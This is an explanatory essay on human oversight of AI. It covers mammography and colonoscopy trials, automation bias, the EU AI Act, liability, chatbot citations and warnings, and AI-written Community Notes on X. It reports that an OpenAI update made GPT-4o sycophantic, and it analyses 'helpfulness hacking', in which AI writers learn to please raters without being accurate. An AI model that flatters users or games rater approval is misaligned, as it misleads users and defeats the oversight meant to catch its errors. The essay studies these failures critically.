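Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. The increase in detection was about 20% among the first 80,000 women, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that it grew because radiologists got used to the system.

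*Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest follow-up, which covers two years. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the confidence interval rules out a larger one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasizes that there were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

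MASAI does not show whether the AI was better than the radiologists, because no group left the decision to the AI alone. Radiologists often overruled it. They were instructed to call back women whose mammograms the AI labelled extra-high risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these 655 women. Calling back all 655 would have added about 400 women, most of whom probably did not have cancer, to the 1,110 who were called back. Radiologists also called back 169 women because of symptoms the women had reported, which the AI could not detect in the images.

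The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also can't show how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. England has started a larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

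### When doctors with AI do worse than the AI

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on doctors who use AI. Sánchez chose the studies without a second reviewer and found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases. Some could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, while others could use only the usual sources. Experts scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used the model.

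The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4, 76% for doctors with it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone, so the doctors who used it gained little of its advantage. Goh and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted it. Rejecting correct suggestions would be under-reliance, whereas most of the experiments described so far found over-reliance. The trial tested none of these explanations, and it used only six cases and no real patients.

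Sánchez offers a possible reason why AI helped with mammograms but not here. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The idea fits the results with drawn paths and written explanations, but no trial has tested it in medicine.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues studied automation bias in 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The last column of the table is an estimate for those 40 mammograms.

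| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%. The less experienced radiologists scored lower than that, and the most experienced scored about the same. We don't know how they would have scored without suggestions, so we can't tell whether they or the system were more accurate. Real systems also make far fewer errors than this invented one, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

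An AI system can also mislead professionals by failing to flag a problem. In a 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues, ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may differ in size in ordinary screening.

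When the AI missed a cancer in MASAI, usually only one reader would have examined the scan, and that reader also saw a low risk score. Such cancers would tend to appear later as interval cancers, which reassuringly did not clearly increase. A hospital that installs a different system would need to test again whether interval cancers increase.

People may also react this way to human advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

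### Losing the skill to check

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, software that marked possible growths on the screen raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without AI after they had begun using it. Using records from four Polish centres, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

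The study was observational, so other changes could explain the drop. The patients examined without AI may have differed in the later months, or the doctors may have been busier. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what was in the records. Without a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, they also couldn't tell whether detection was falling anyway. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have been paying less attention rather than losing ability, and three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts. Sánchez found no other study that measured loss of skill directly.

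If the effect is real, it weakens oversight. Suppose software misses ten of every 100 adenomas, and a doctor finds five of those ten. If the doctor's skill falls by a fifth, they find only four, and the pair misses six adenomas instead of five. This loss is small while the software works, but if the hospital has to switch it off, the doctor's weaker skill affects every patient. Being able to stop a system is much less useful when nobody can do the work well without it. Hospitals also need skilled doctors to establish the correct answers for testing the next system, and trainees who always work with AI may never acquire that skill.

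General training about AI may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. In a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. The researchers put serious errors into the suggestions that some of the doctors saw for three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

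Sánchez proposes that doctors form their own view before consulting the AI, check disagreements explicitly, and regularly practise without it. Nobody has tested whether these habits preserve diagnostic skill. The MASAI radiologists partly followed the first habit by reading each image before turning on the AI's marks. Airlines similarly encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

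If the software helps as much as it did in the randomized trial, doctors who practise on patients without it would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of every 100 patients. They could practise on recorded examinations instead, but watching a recording does not exercise their skill in moving the camera.

Hospitals could also measure doctors' unaided performance at regular intervals, as Sánchez suggests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged 34 unaided colonoscopies each after AI arrived, so such an audit could reveal a decline across a large group of doctors but could not reliably show which of them had declined.

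### Chess after the engines got better

Chess shows how a human partner can become less useful as machines improve. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, two amateurs using three computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Their main skill was knowing how to use the programs and when to trust each one. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use these programs and have days to think, nearly every game is now a draw.

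People can still learn from a program they can't improve. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns linked to its choice of moves, then kept those that were unusual in human games and that another program could learn from examples.

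Four grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four improved, but the study was very small and had no comparison group, so practice alone could explain the improvement. The study also counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so it shows that experts can learn to think more like a stronger system but doesn't show that they can catch its mistakes.

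### What effective oversight requires

A professional who understands a system still needs time and authority to act on that understanding. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four conditions for effective oversight set out by Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024). *Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the system and the consequences of stepping in. *Self-control* is the ability to direct one's own actions, which tiredness or threats can prevent. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly, which bad working conditions can weaken.

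*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work with a framework from a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The framework divides access to information into three parts: the relevant signs must be available, and the person must notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available.

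The framework also gives different people different tasks. A radiologist can correct one patient's report, while others watch the system's results over weeks or enforce legal requirements. For example, hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 test on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. This AI was weak, but doctors who saw its alerts one patient at a time could not easily tell how often it failed, so someone had to collect the results.

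Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This test is an important addition to the four conditions because a well-informed, rested and conscientious reviewer can still spoil more right answers than they fix wrong ones, as Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results suggest. Gaube's team applied their framework on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They have not shown that organizations using the framework make fewer errors.

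### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine and hiring. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table compares the article with the four conditions.

| Condition | What a radiologist would need | What Article 14 covers |
|---|---|---|
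| Causal power | Authority to overrule the AI's score | The ability to disregard or override an output and to stop the system |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of the kinds of cancer the AI tends to miss | The ability to understand the system's limits, notice faults and interpret its output |
| Self-control | Enough rest and time to judge each image | Awareness of automation bias, but nothing specific on tiredness or workload |
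| Fitting intentions | A wish to find errors rather than just finish the list | Nothing specific |

Article 26 also requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers some of what Article 14 leaves out, but it does not specify how much time a radiologist should have for each image.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that people be able to remain aware of it. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a long course on AI and still did worse when given wrong suggestions. The article also doesn't require anyone to show that a person and the system together make fewer errors than the system alone. A hospital might therefore meet the article's requirements with a reviewer who lowers accuracy.

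The requirements do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. According to Sánchez, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, including most medical devices that use AI. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

### Who takes the blame

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system and gives a radiologist 20 seconds to approve each result. The radiologist approves a wrong result, and a patient is harmed. The radiologist signed the report, but the hospital chose the system and set the time limit.

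The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper that The Straits Times quotes, Elish argues that a person in a highly automated system may similarly bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails. This can happen even if nobody planned it. Blaming that person is unfair and leaves the cause in place, since replacing the radiologist does nothing about the 20 seconds.

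Sánchez points out that a doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for a misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a right recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. He also cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

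In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that rely on this kind of oversight and argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. He adds that requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it gives agencies an excuse to use faulty systems and lets them blame the person doing the checking. Green would make an agency justify using the system at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow the system. MASAI provides much of the evidence he would require for one way of dividing work between radiologists and AI.

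Green's criticism is compatible with holding someone responsible. A patient needs someone who can explain a decision, reconsider it when new facts emerge, and investigate if it turns out to be wrong. Professionals can do this without being more accurate than the system, and they may also have information it lacks, such as the symptoms that led radiologists to call back 169 women in MASAI. But if their signature is supposed to guarantee that the system's answer is correct, they are promising something they may have no way to verify.

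A fairer arrangement would match each person's responsibility to what they control. The radiologist would answer for reading the images carefully, considering what the patient has said, and reporting suspicious results. It would help if doctors followed Sokol's advice to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and not to count "the AI said so" as a reason. The hospital's managers would answer for choosing and testing the system, giving staff enough time, and switching it off if its results get worse. An outside examiner could question them about these decisions, as in a comprehension audit.

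Some AI systems already work without a specialist signing off their results. In a trial with 900 people who had diabetes, one such system checked photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. It detected 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without such damage. When a system like this misses a case, there is no reviewer to blame, so the clinic and the manufacturer have to agree in advance which of them will be responsible to the patient.

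## What would chatbots and AI search have to change?

Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no professional to check the answer. Chatbots and AI search services rely on users to do the checking, and offer them links to sources, a general warning, and buttons for approving or rejecting the answer. They also treat most questions alike, whether the user wants a film recommendation or a drug dose.

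### Citations that few people open

*Citation support* is the share of citations whose source backs the sentence beside it. *Coverage* is the share of claims that have a citation. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and cites one source for each of six, and five of those sources back their claims. Support is 83% and coverage is 60%, but the reader can confirm only half of the claims. A service could raise its support score by citing sources only for easy claims, so an audit has to measure both.

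In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang asked people to audit four AI search services, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. About 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, but only 51.5% of the sentences in the answers were fully supported by citations. Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations.

Those services are long out of date. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, led a much larger audit. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to questions about the news, all from free versions of the assistants.

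| Assistant | Answers with any significant fault | Answers with a significant sourcing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The audit counts both poor support and poor coverage as sourcing faults and doesn't give a separate figure for each. In one example, Gemini credited a claim to Radio France but linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information. Only 20% of answers had a significant accuracy fault, so at least 11% had a significant sourcing fault without one, which means a bad citation doesn't prove the answer wrong.

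The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with the assistants for readers. The assistants had also improved, as the share of answers with a significant fault in the BBC's part of the audit fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Even so, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports similar results from a Polish replication presented in January 2026. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

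Some links don't lead to an article. Every day for a month, the journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots for the day's news from Québec and the exact address of each source. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, 311 of the 839 links he received led to an article. The chatbot's summary was fully accurate for only 142 of those.

Few users would notice, because they rarely open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

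The records can't show that the summaries caused this difference. Questions and longer searches produce summaries more often, and many of these searches may need only a short answer. Pew also collected no more than three links from each summary, so it may have missed some clicks.

People report clicking more often in surveys. According to Press Gazette, 42% of those who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), which draws on the same survey, warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better. People who get news from chatbots were more likely than those who get it from search engines to say they click to verify something. In a British survey for a publishers' association, described in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*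 (Reeves, 2026), only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer.

Users can also question the chatbot, but they are then asking the same system that made the claim. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of conversations. When users replied to a claim that could be checked, 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed the claim. Of the answers in these exchanges, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The true share with links may be higher because the collections did not preserve every source that users saw on screen.

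A stronger system gives people even less reason to open the sources it cites, and those sources show less of the work behind its answer. The founder of a technology company points out in a TechRadar opinion article that an AI system can scan thousands of pages, while the person approving its answer sees a summary and a few links.

The service should therefore check its own citations before it shows them. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, and a separate model can check whether it supports the sentence. The screen could then show the quotation beside the claim and mark any claim that has no source. In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, selected quotations helped beginners but added little once raters had practised. Checking and showing quotations would make answers slower and more expensive to produce, and longer to read. Companies could also pay people to audit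 a random sample of answers and publish the results for support and coverage. The EBU asks them to publish their results regularly for each language and country.

The few people who open an AI answer's sources could help its other readers. If 10,000 people see the same AI summary and 1% open a source, 100 people could notice if the source doesn't support the claim. A button labelled "The source doesn't say this" would let any of them alert the service. The idea is untested, and it wouldn't help with most chatbot conversations, which have only one reader.

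### Warnings that appear beside every answer

The notice below ChatGPT's answers has read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." This helps only people who know which information is important and how to check it. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, assumes that most users will ignore the notice.

In one experiment, a general warning did help. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two difficult questions from a law school entrance test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be right or wrong, and answered again. Some saw the advice unchanged. Others saw it with a fixed warning, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or rewritten so that it did not state the answer directly.

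These changes reduced over-reliance but generally also made people reject more good advice. Only the fixed warning helped people tell when to follow the advice, and only on the law school questions. Highlighting uncertain words, the version closest to a warning about a particular claim, had the least effect.

The researchers chose questions that people couldn't look up, so the experiment shows that a warning can make people think again, but not that it makes them check a source. Participants had also already committed to their own answers, which most chatbot users have not done.

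*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study by a school student, found that the position of a warning made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. Some of the 52 participants took the warning as a sign of honesty and trusted the answer more. The ratings are hard to interpret because people who had seen no warning still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.40 for those who saw it in bold.

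A general warning is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to doubt. If it makes people randomly reject answers from a system that is 99% accurate, they reject about 99 right answers for every wrong one.

Services could make a warning about a particular claim more useful by reporting something they had found, such as "These two sources give different doses" or "No source confirms this date." Users would then know what to look up. The evidence for this is indirect, because experiments have mostly tested signs of the model's own uncertainty, such as highlighted words and confidence scores, with disappointing results. Warnings based on what the service found in its sources still need to be tested.

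Such warnings can also mislead users even when they are right, because users may assume that the service has checked every claim without a warning. A company would have to compare how often people accept errors in unmarked claims with how often they accept errors when there are no warnings at all.

### What an approval button measures

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer. A click shows whether the user liked the answer. If the company treats a thumbs-up as a sign that the answer was correct, it assumes that the user could recognize a correct answer.

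In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept the model's tendency to please in check. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

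User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for a release measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

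OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from the other changes. But user approval could favour a worse model. Suppose a company compares two versions and only 10% of users can tell whether an answer is right. Those users approve right answers and reject wrong ones, while everyone else goes by how pleasant and confident the answer sounds.

| | Plain version | Agreeable version |
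|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 95% | 90% |
| Approved by users who can judge | 95% | 90% |
| Approved by users who cannot judge | 60% | 80% |
| Approved overall | 63.5% | 81% |

The agreeable version gets far more approval, although it is wrong twice as often. With these numbers, the plain version would get more approval only if over 80% of users could judge the answers, and fewer users can do so as systems take on harder questions. If the company then trains the model on the clicks, the training can make the remaining errors more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found with human ratings.

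After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a release, even when users like the model. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions. Those impressions should help catch faults of tone, which a tester can notice in conversation, but they would help less with wrong answers in a field the tester doesn't know.

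Approval is still useful for questions on which the user is the authority, such as whether an explanation was clear or a joke was funny. A redesigned interface could ask "Was this helpful?" separately from "Did you find out whether it was correct?" Users who answer "yes" to the second question could say how, for example by running the code or asking a pharmacist. The company would count only these reports as evidence of accuracy. It could also send experts the answers that got a thumbs-down and a random sample of the rest, since people may like a wrong answer.

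Few users would probably answer the second question, and those who did might not be typical. People also make mistakes when they check. The reports would therefore be more useful for finding errors than for estimating how common errors are.

### Matching the check to the question

Chatbots usually answer a question about a heart medicine in the same format as one about a film, and they rarely decline to answer. The assistants refused only 17 (0.5%) of the full set of 3,113 questions that the EBU and its partners asked, compared with 3% in the earlier BBC round.

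Yet the risk of error varied greatly between questions. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant faults in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A service that records how often it gets different questions wrong could check its answers more carefully where errors are common, as well as where they would do more harm.

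| Question | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which film should I watch tonight? | None | The user may waste an evening |
| When does the museum open? | A quotation from the museum's website | The page may be out of date |
| Can you write a program to rename my photos? | A test that runs on copies of a few files | Other files may have unusual names |
| Is this clause in my lease enforceable? | A second, independent system, then a lawyer if the two disagree | Both systems may make the same mistake |
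| Can I stop taking my heart medicine? | Referral to a doctor or pharmacist | The user has to wait |

Suppose one of these checks takes two minutes and catches half of a system's errors. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, people prevent one error for every 200 answers they check, which takes almost seven hours. That time is well spent if it prevents a hospital stay, but not if it only saves someone from a bad film. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, preventing one error takes about 67 hours. As systems improve, it therefore makes sense to drop checks on many ordinary questions and keep them where one mistake could be disastrous.

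Someone has to decide which questions are serious, and the wording of a question may not show whether it is. "How long does cooked rice keep?" may come from a student with leftovers or from someone cooking for a hospital ward. The service can ask, but people will tire of explaining themselves before every answer.

Referral is also expensive. If a service receives a million questions about medicines a day and refers 2% of them to pharmacists for five minutes each, it needs about 208 pharmacists working eight-hour days. The service could send more people to their own doctors at no cost, and a company worried about lawsuits might do this for almost every medical question. Referrals would have the same weakness as general warnings, because users could not tell which referrals mattered.

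### A question about ibuprofen

Suppose a 70-year-old man asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen for back pain? I take ramipril for my blood pressure." He also takes a water tablet, which makes the body get rid of fluid, but he doesn't mention it because he thinks of it as something for his swollen ankles. Taking all three together can injure the kidneys, especially in older people.

With today's interfaces, the chatbot might reply that a few days of ibuprofen is fine for most people but can raise blood pressure. It links to a general page about ibuprofen that supports both statements, and the usual warning appears at the bottom. The man doesn't open the link, takes the tablets, and clicks thumbs-up because his back feels better. The problem depends on something the chatbot never asked about, so neither the citation nor his approval reveals it.

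A good chatbot might ask about other medicines anyway. A redesigned service would require this step and add others. In the table, "untested" means that none of the experiments described so far tested the step.

| Step | What the man sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing facts | "Which other medicines do you take, including water tablets? Do you have kidney problems?" | Untested |
| Show quoted evidence | A sentence from the ramipril leaflet about this kind of painkiller, beside the advice | Partly tested: quotations helped beginners check general facts, but not patients deciding about a medicine |
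| Use a second, independent system | The result from a pharmacy program that checks his medicines against a database | Untested in a chatbot |
| Give a specific warning | "Don't take ibuprofen with these two medicines until a pharmacist has advised you." | Untested; general warnings and signs of uncertainty have had mixed results |
| Refer him to a person | A button that sends his question and list of medicines to a pharmacist | Untested |
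| Ask about the outcome | A message the next day: "What did the pharmacist advise?" | Untested |

The redesign omits a test the man can run himself, because trying the tablets to see what happens would be dangerous. It also omits a confidence score, because the chatbot could be highly confident about ibuprofen and ramipril without knowing about the water tablet.

Each step can fail. The man may forget a medicine, the database may be incomplete, and the pharmacist may be busy until the next day while his back still hurts. He may then ask another chatbot that answers at once. The service also has to store a list of his medicines, which he may not want to share. People who take no other medicines need the check least, so they should be able to finish after the first question. Otherwise the extra work will drive them away.

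A company could test the redesign without putting patients at risk. Volunteers would receive a description of an invented patient, ask the chatbot on that patient's behalf, and decide whether the patient should take ibuprofen. Some of the invented patients should be able to take it safely, so that the test also counts volunteers who needlessly decide against it. If 20% of volunteers made the dangerous choice with the present interface and 10% did so with the new one, about 200 people in each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group should see the system's best answer with no checks, because better advice alone might prevent most mistakes.

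## What would replace the human judge on sites that rely on one?

A chatbot's answer usually has one reader. On many other services, several people judge the same contribution, and their judgments determine what everyone else sees. X, formerly Twitter, shows corrections that its users rate as helpful. Stack Overflow ranks answers to programming questions by votes, Wikipedia's editors check each other's changes, and journals ask researchers to review papers.

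Combining judgements helps only if people are right more often than wrong. Suppose 101 people vote independently on which of two answers is correct. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a persuasive wrong answer lowers that chance to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more voters makes a wrong result more likely.

### How X scores a Community Note

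On X, volunteers can attach a *Community Note*, a short correction with a source, to a post they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). With a simple average, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. X instead uses a formula that Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out:

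predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The rater term is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The last term captures agreement among like-minded people, because it is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term captures what the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

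An algorithm finds the values that best fit all past ratings. It is given no data on who is on the left or right, but the viewpoints it finds closely match political leaning (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

In the invented example below, the overall mean is 0.3 and the rater terms are zero. Eight raters have a viewpoint of +1 and two have −1.

| | Partisan note | Broadly accepted note |
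|---|---|---|
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from each of the eight | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Predicted rating from each of the two | 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both notes have the same average, but if X requires a score of at least 0.4 to show a note, only the second appears. The algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so those notes stay hidden.

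The score measures agreement between people who usually disagree, not accuracy, though the two can go together. In a 2024 study of human-written notes about COVID-19 vaccines, Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% were entirely accurate.

### AI writes and people rate

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, proposed that AI systems write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. They argued that trust in a note depends on who evaluates it rather than who drafts it. They also suggested training the AI writers on the ratings.

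X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025 and labels AI notes for raters. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X limits the number of notes each AI writer can submit. The limit depends on the share of a writer's recent notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A writer with a difference of 10 percentage points can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 points can submit 500. Human writers average a difference of about 1.4 points.

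People still decide which notes X shows, and raters have liked the AI notes. From September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI writers produced half of all the notes X showed, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. The largest AI writer belongs to X's own Community Notes team. Miller and colleagues, who built it, report that in June it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of the ratings.

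Li and Bakker's field test gives a better idea of what raters liked. They ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest.

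Raters could also tag a note with reasons, and they praised the AI notes more often for good sources and unbiased language. But among ratings that were not fully positive, they tagged AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). They also tagged more AI notes as unnecessary, often because the system had taken a joke literally. The AI writer's advantage therefore seems to come from sourcing and tone. None of these studies checked whether the notes were accurate.

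### When raters reward the wrong thing

Li and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI system learns to write notes that raters find convincing but that aren't true. X's own AI writer could learn to do this too, because nearly every stage favours notes that raters are likely to approve. Its developers trained one of its models on notes people had found helpful. Other models discard drafts that raters would probably dislike, and the system can delete a published note after only three ratings. One stage, however, checks evidence by comparing pictures and videos in a post with screenshots of the note's sources.

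Raters miss some problems with sources. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 check whether 634 health notes that raters had found helpful cited relevant sources and described them correctly. Only about 75% passed both checks. One note responded to a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had given 90% of vaccinated people a heart condition, but its source was a general page about heart disease that didn't mention the vaccines. A note can be true even if its source doesn't support it, and the 75% figure depends on a model's judgement. Two experts reviewed the 89 notes that had relevant sources but were judged to describe them incorrectly, and sorted their faults into unsupported claims, misreadings and overgeneralizations.

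Raters resist some kinds of rhetoric better than others. *Truth with a Twist* (Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva, 2026) used software to look for persuasion techniques in about two million notes. The number of techniques in a note barely correlated with its rating (0.039). But notes that oversimplified consequences tended to get higher ratings, while those that appealed to patriotism tended to get lower ones. Both studies used notes from before X allowed AI writers, so they can't show how much AI writers exploit these preferences.

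Raters may also reject accurate notes. In Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the operator of an AI writer reports that its notes on subjects such as body odour do well, while notes saying that studies show COVID-19 vaccines are safe are received very negatively. X's limits then push writers towards easy subjects. In October 2026, the media watchdog NewsGuard found no visible note on 176 of 189 posts that spread false claims about the US midterm elections, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). Requiring opposing camps to agree on a note keeps each from publishing its own propaganda but also allows each to block corrections.

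X could keep using user ratings for questions that users can answer, such as whether a note is clear and whether the post needs one. To measure accuracy, it could pay fact-checkers to investigate a random sample of the notes it shows, and publish separate error rates for AI and human writers. If the AI notes' error rate rose while their ratings stayed high, that would suggest helpfulness hacking.

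### Rankings built from users' votes

AI companies also use votes to show that their models are good. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with a formula similar to the one for chess ratings. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the chance that a user prefers the first is

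1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*) / 400)).

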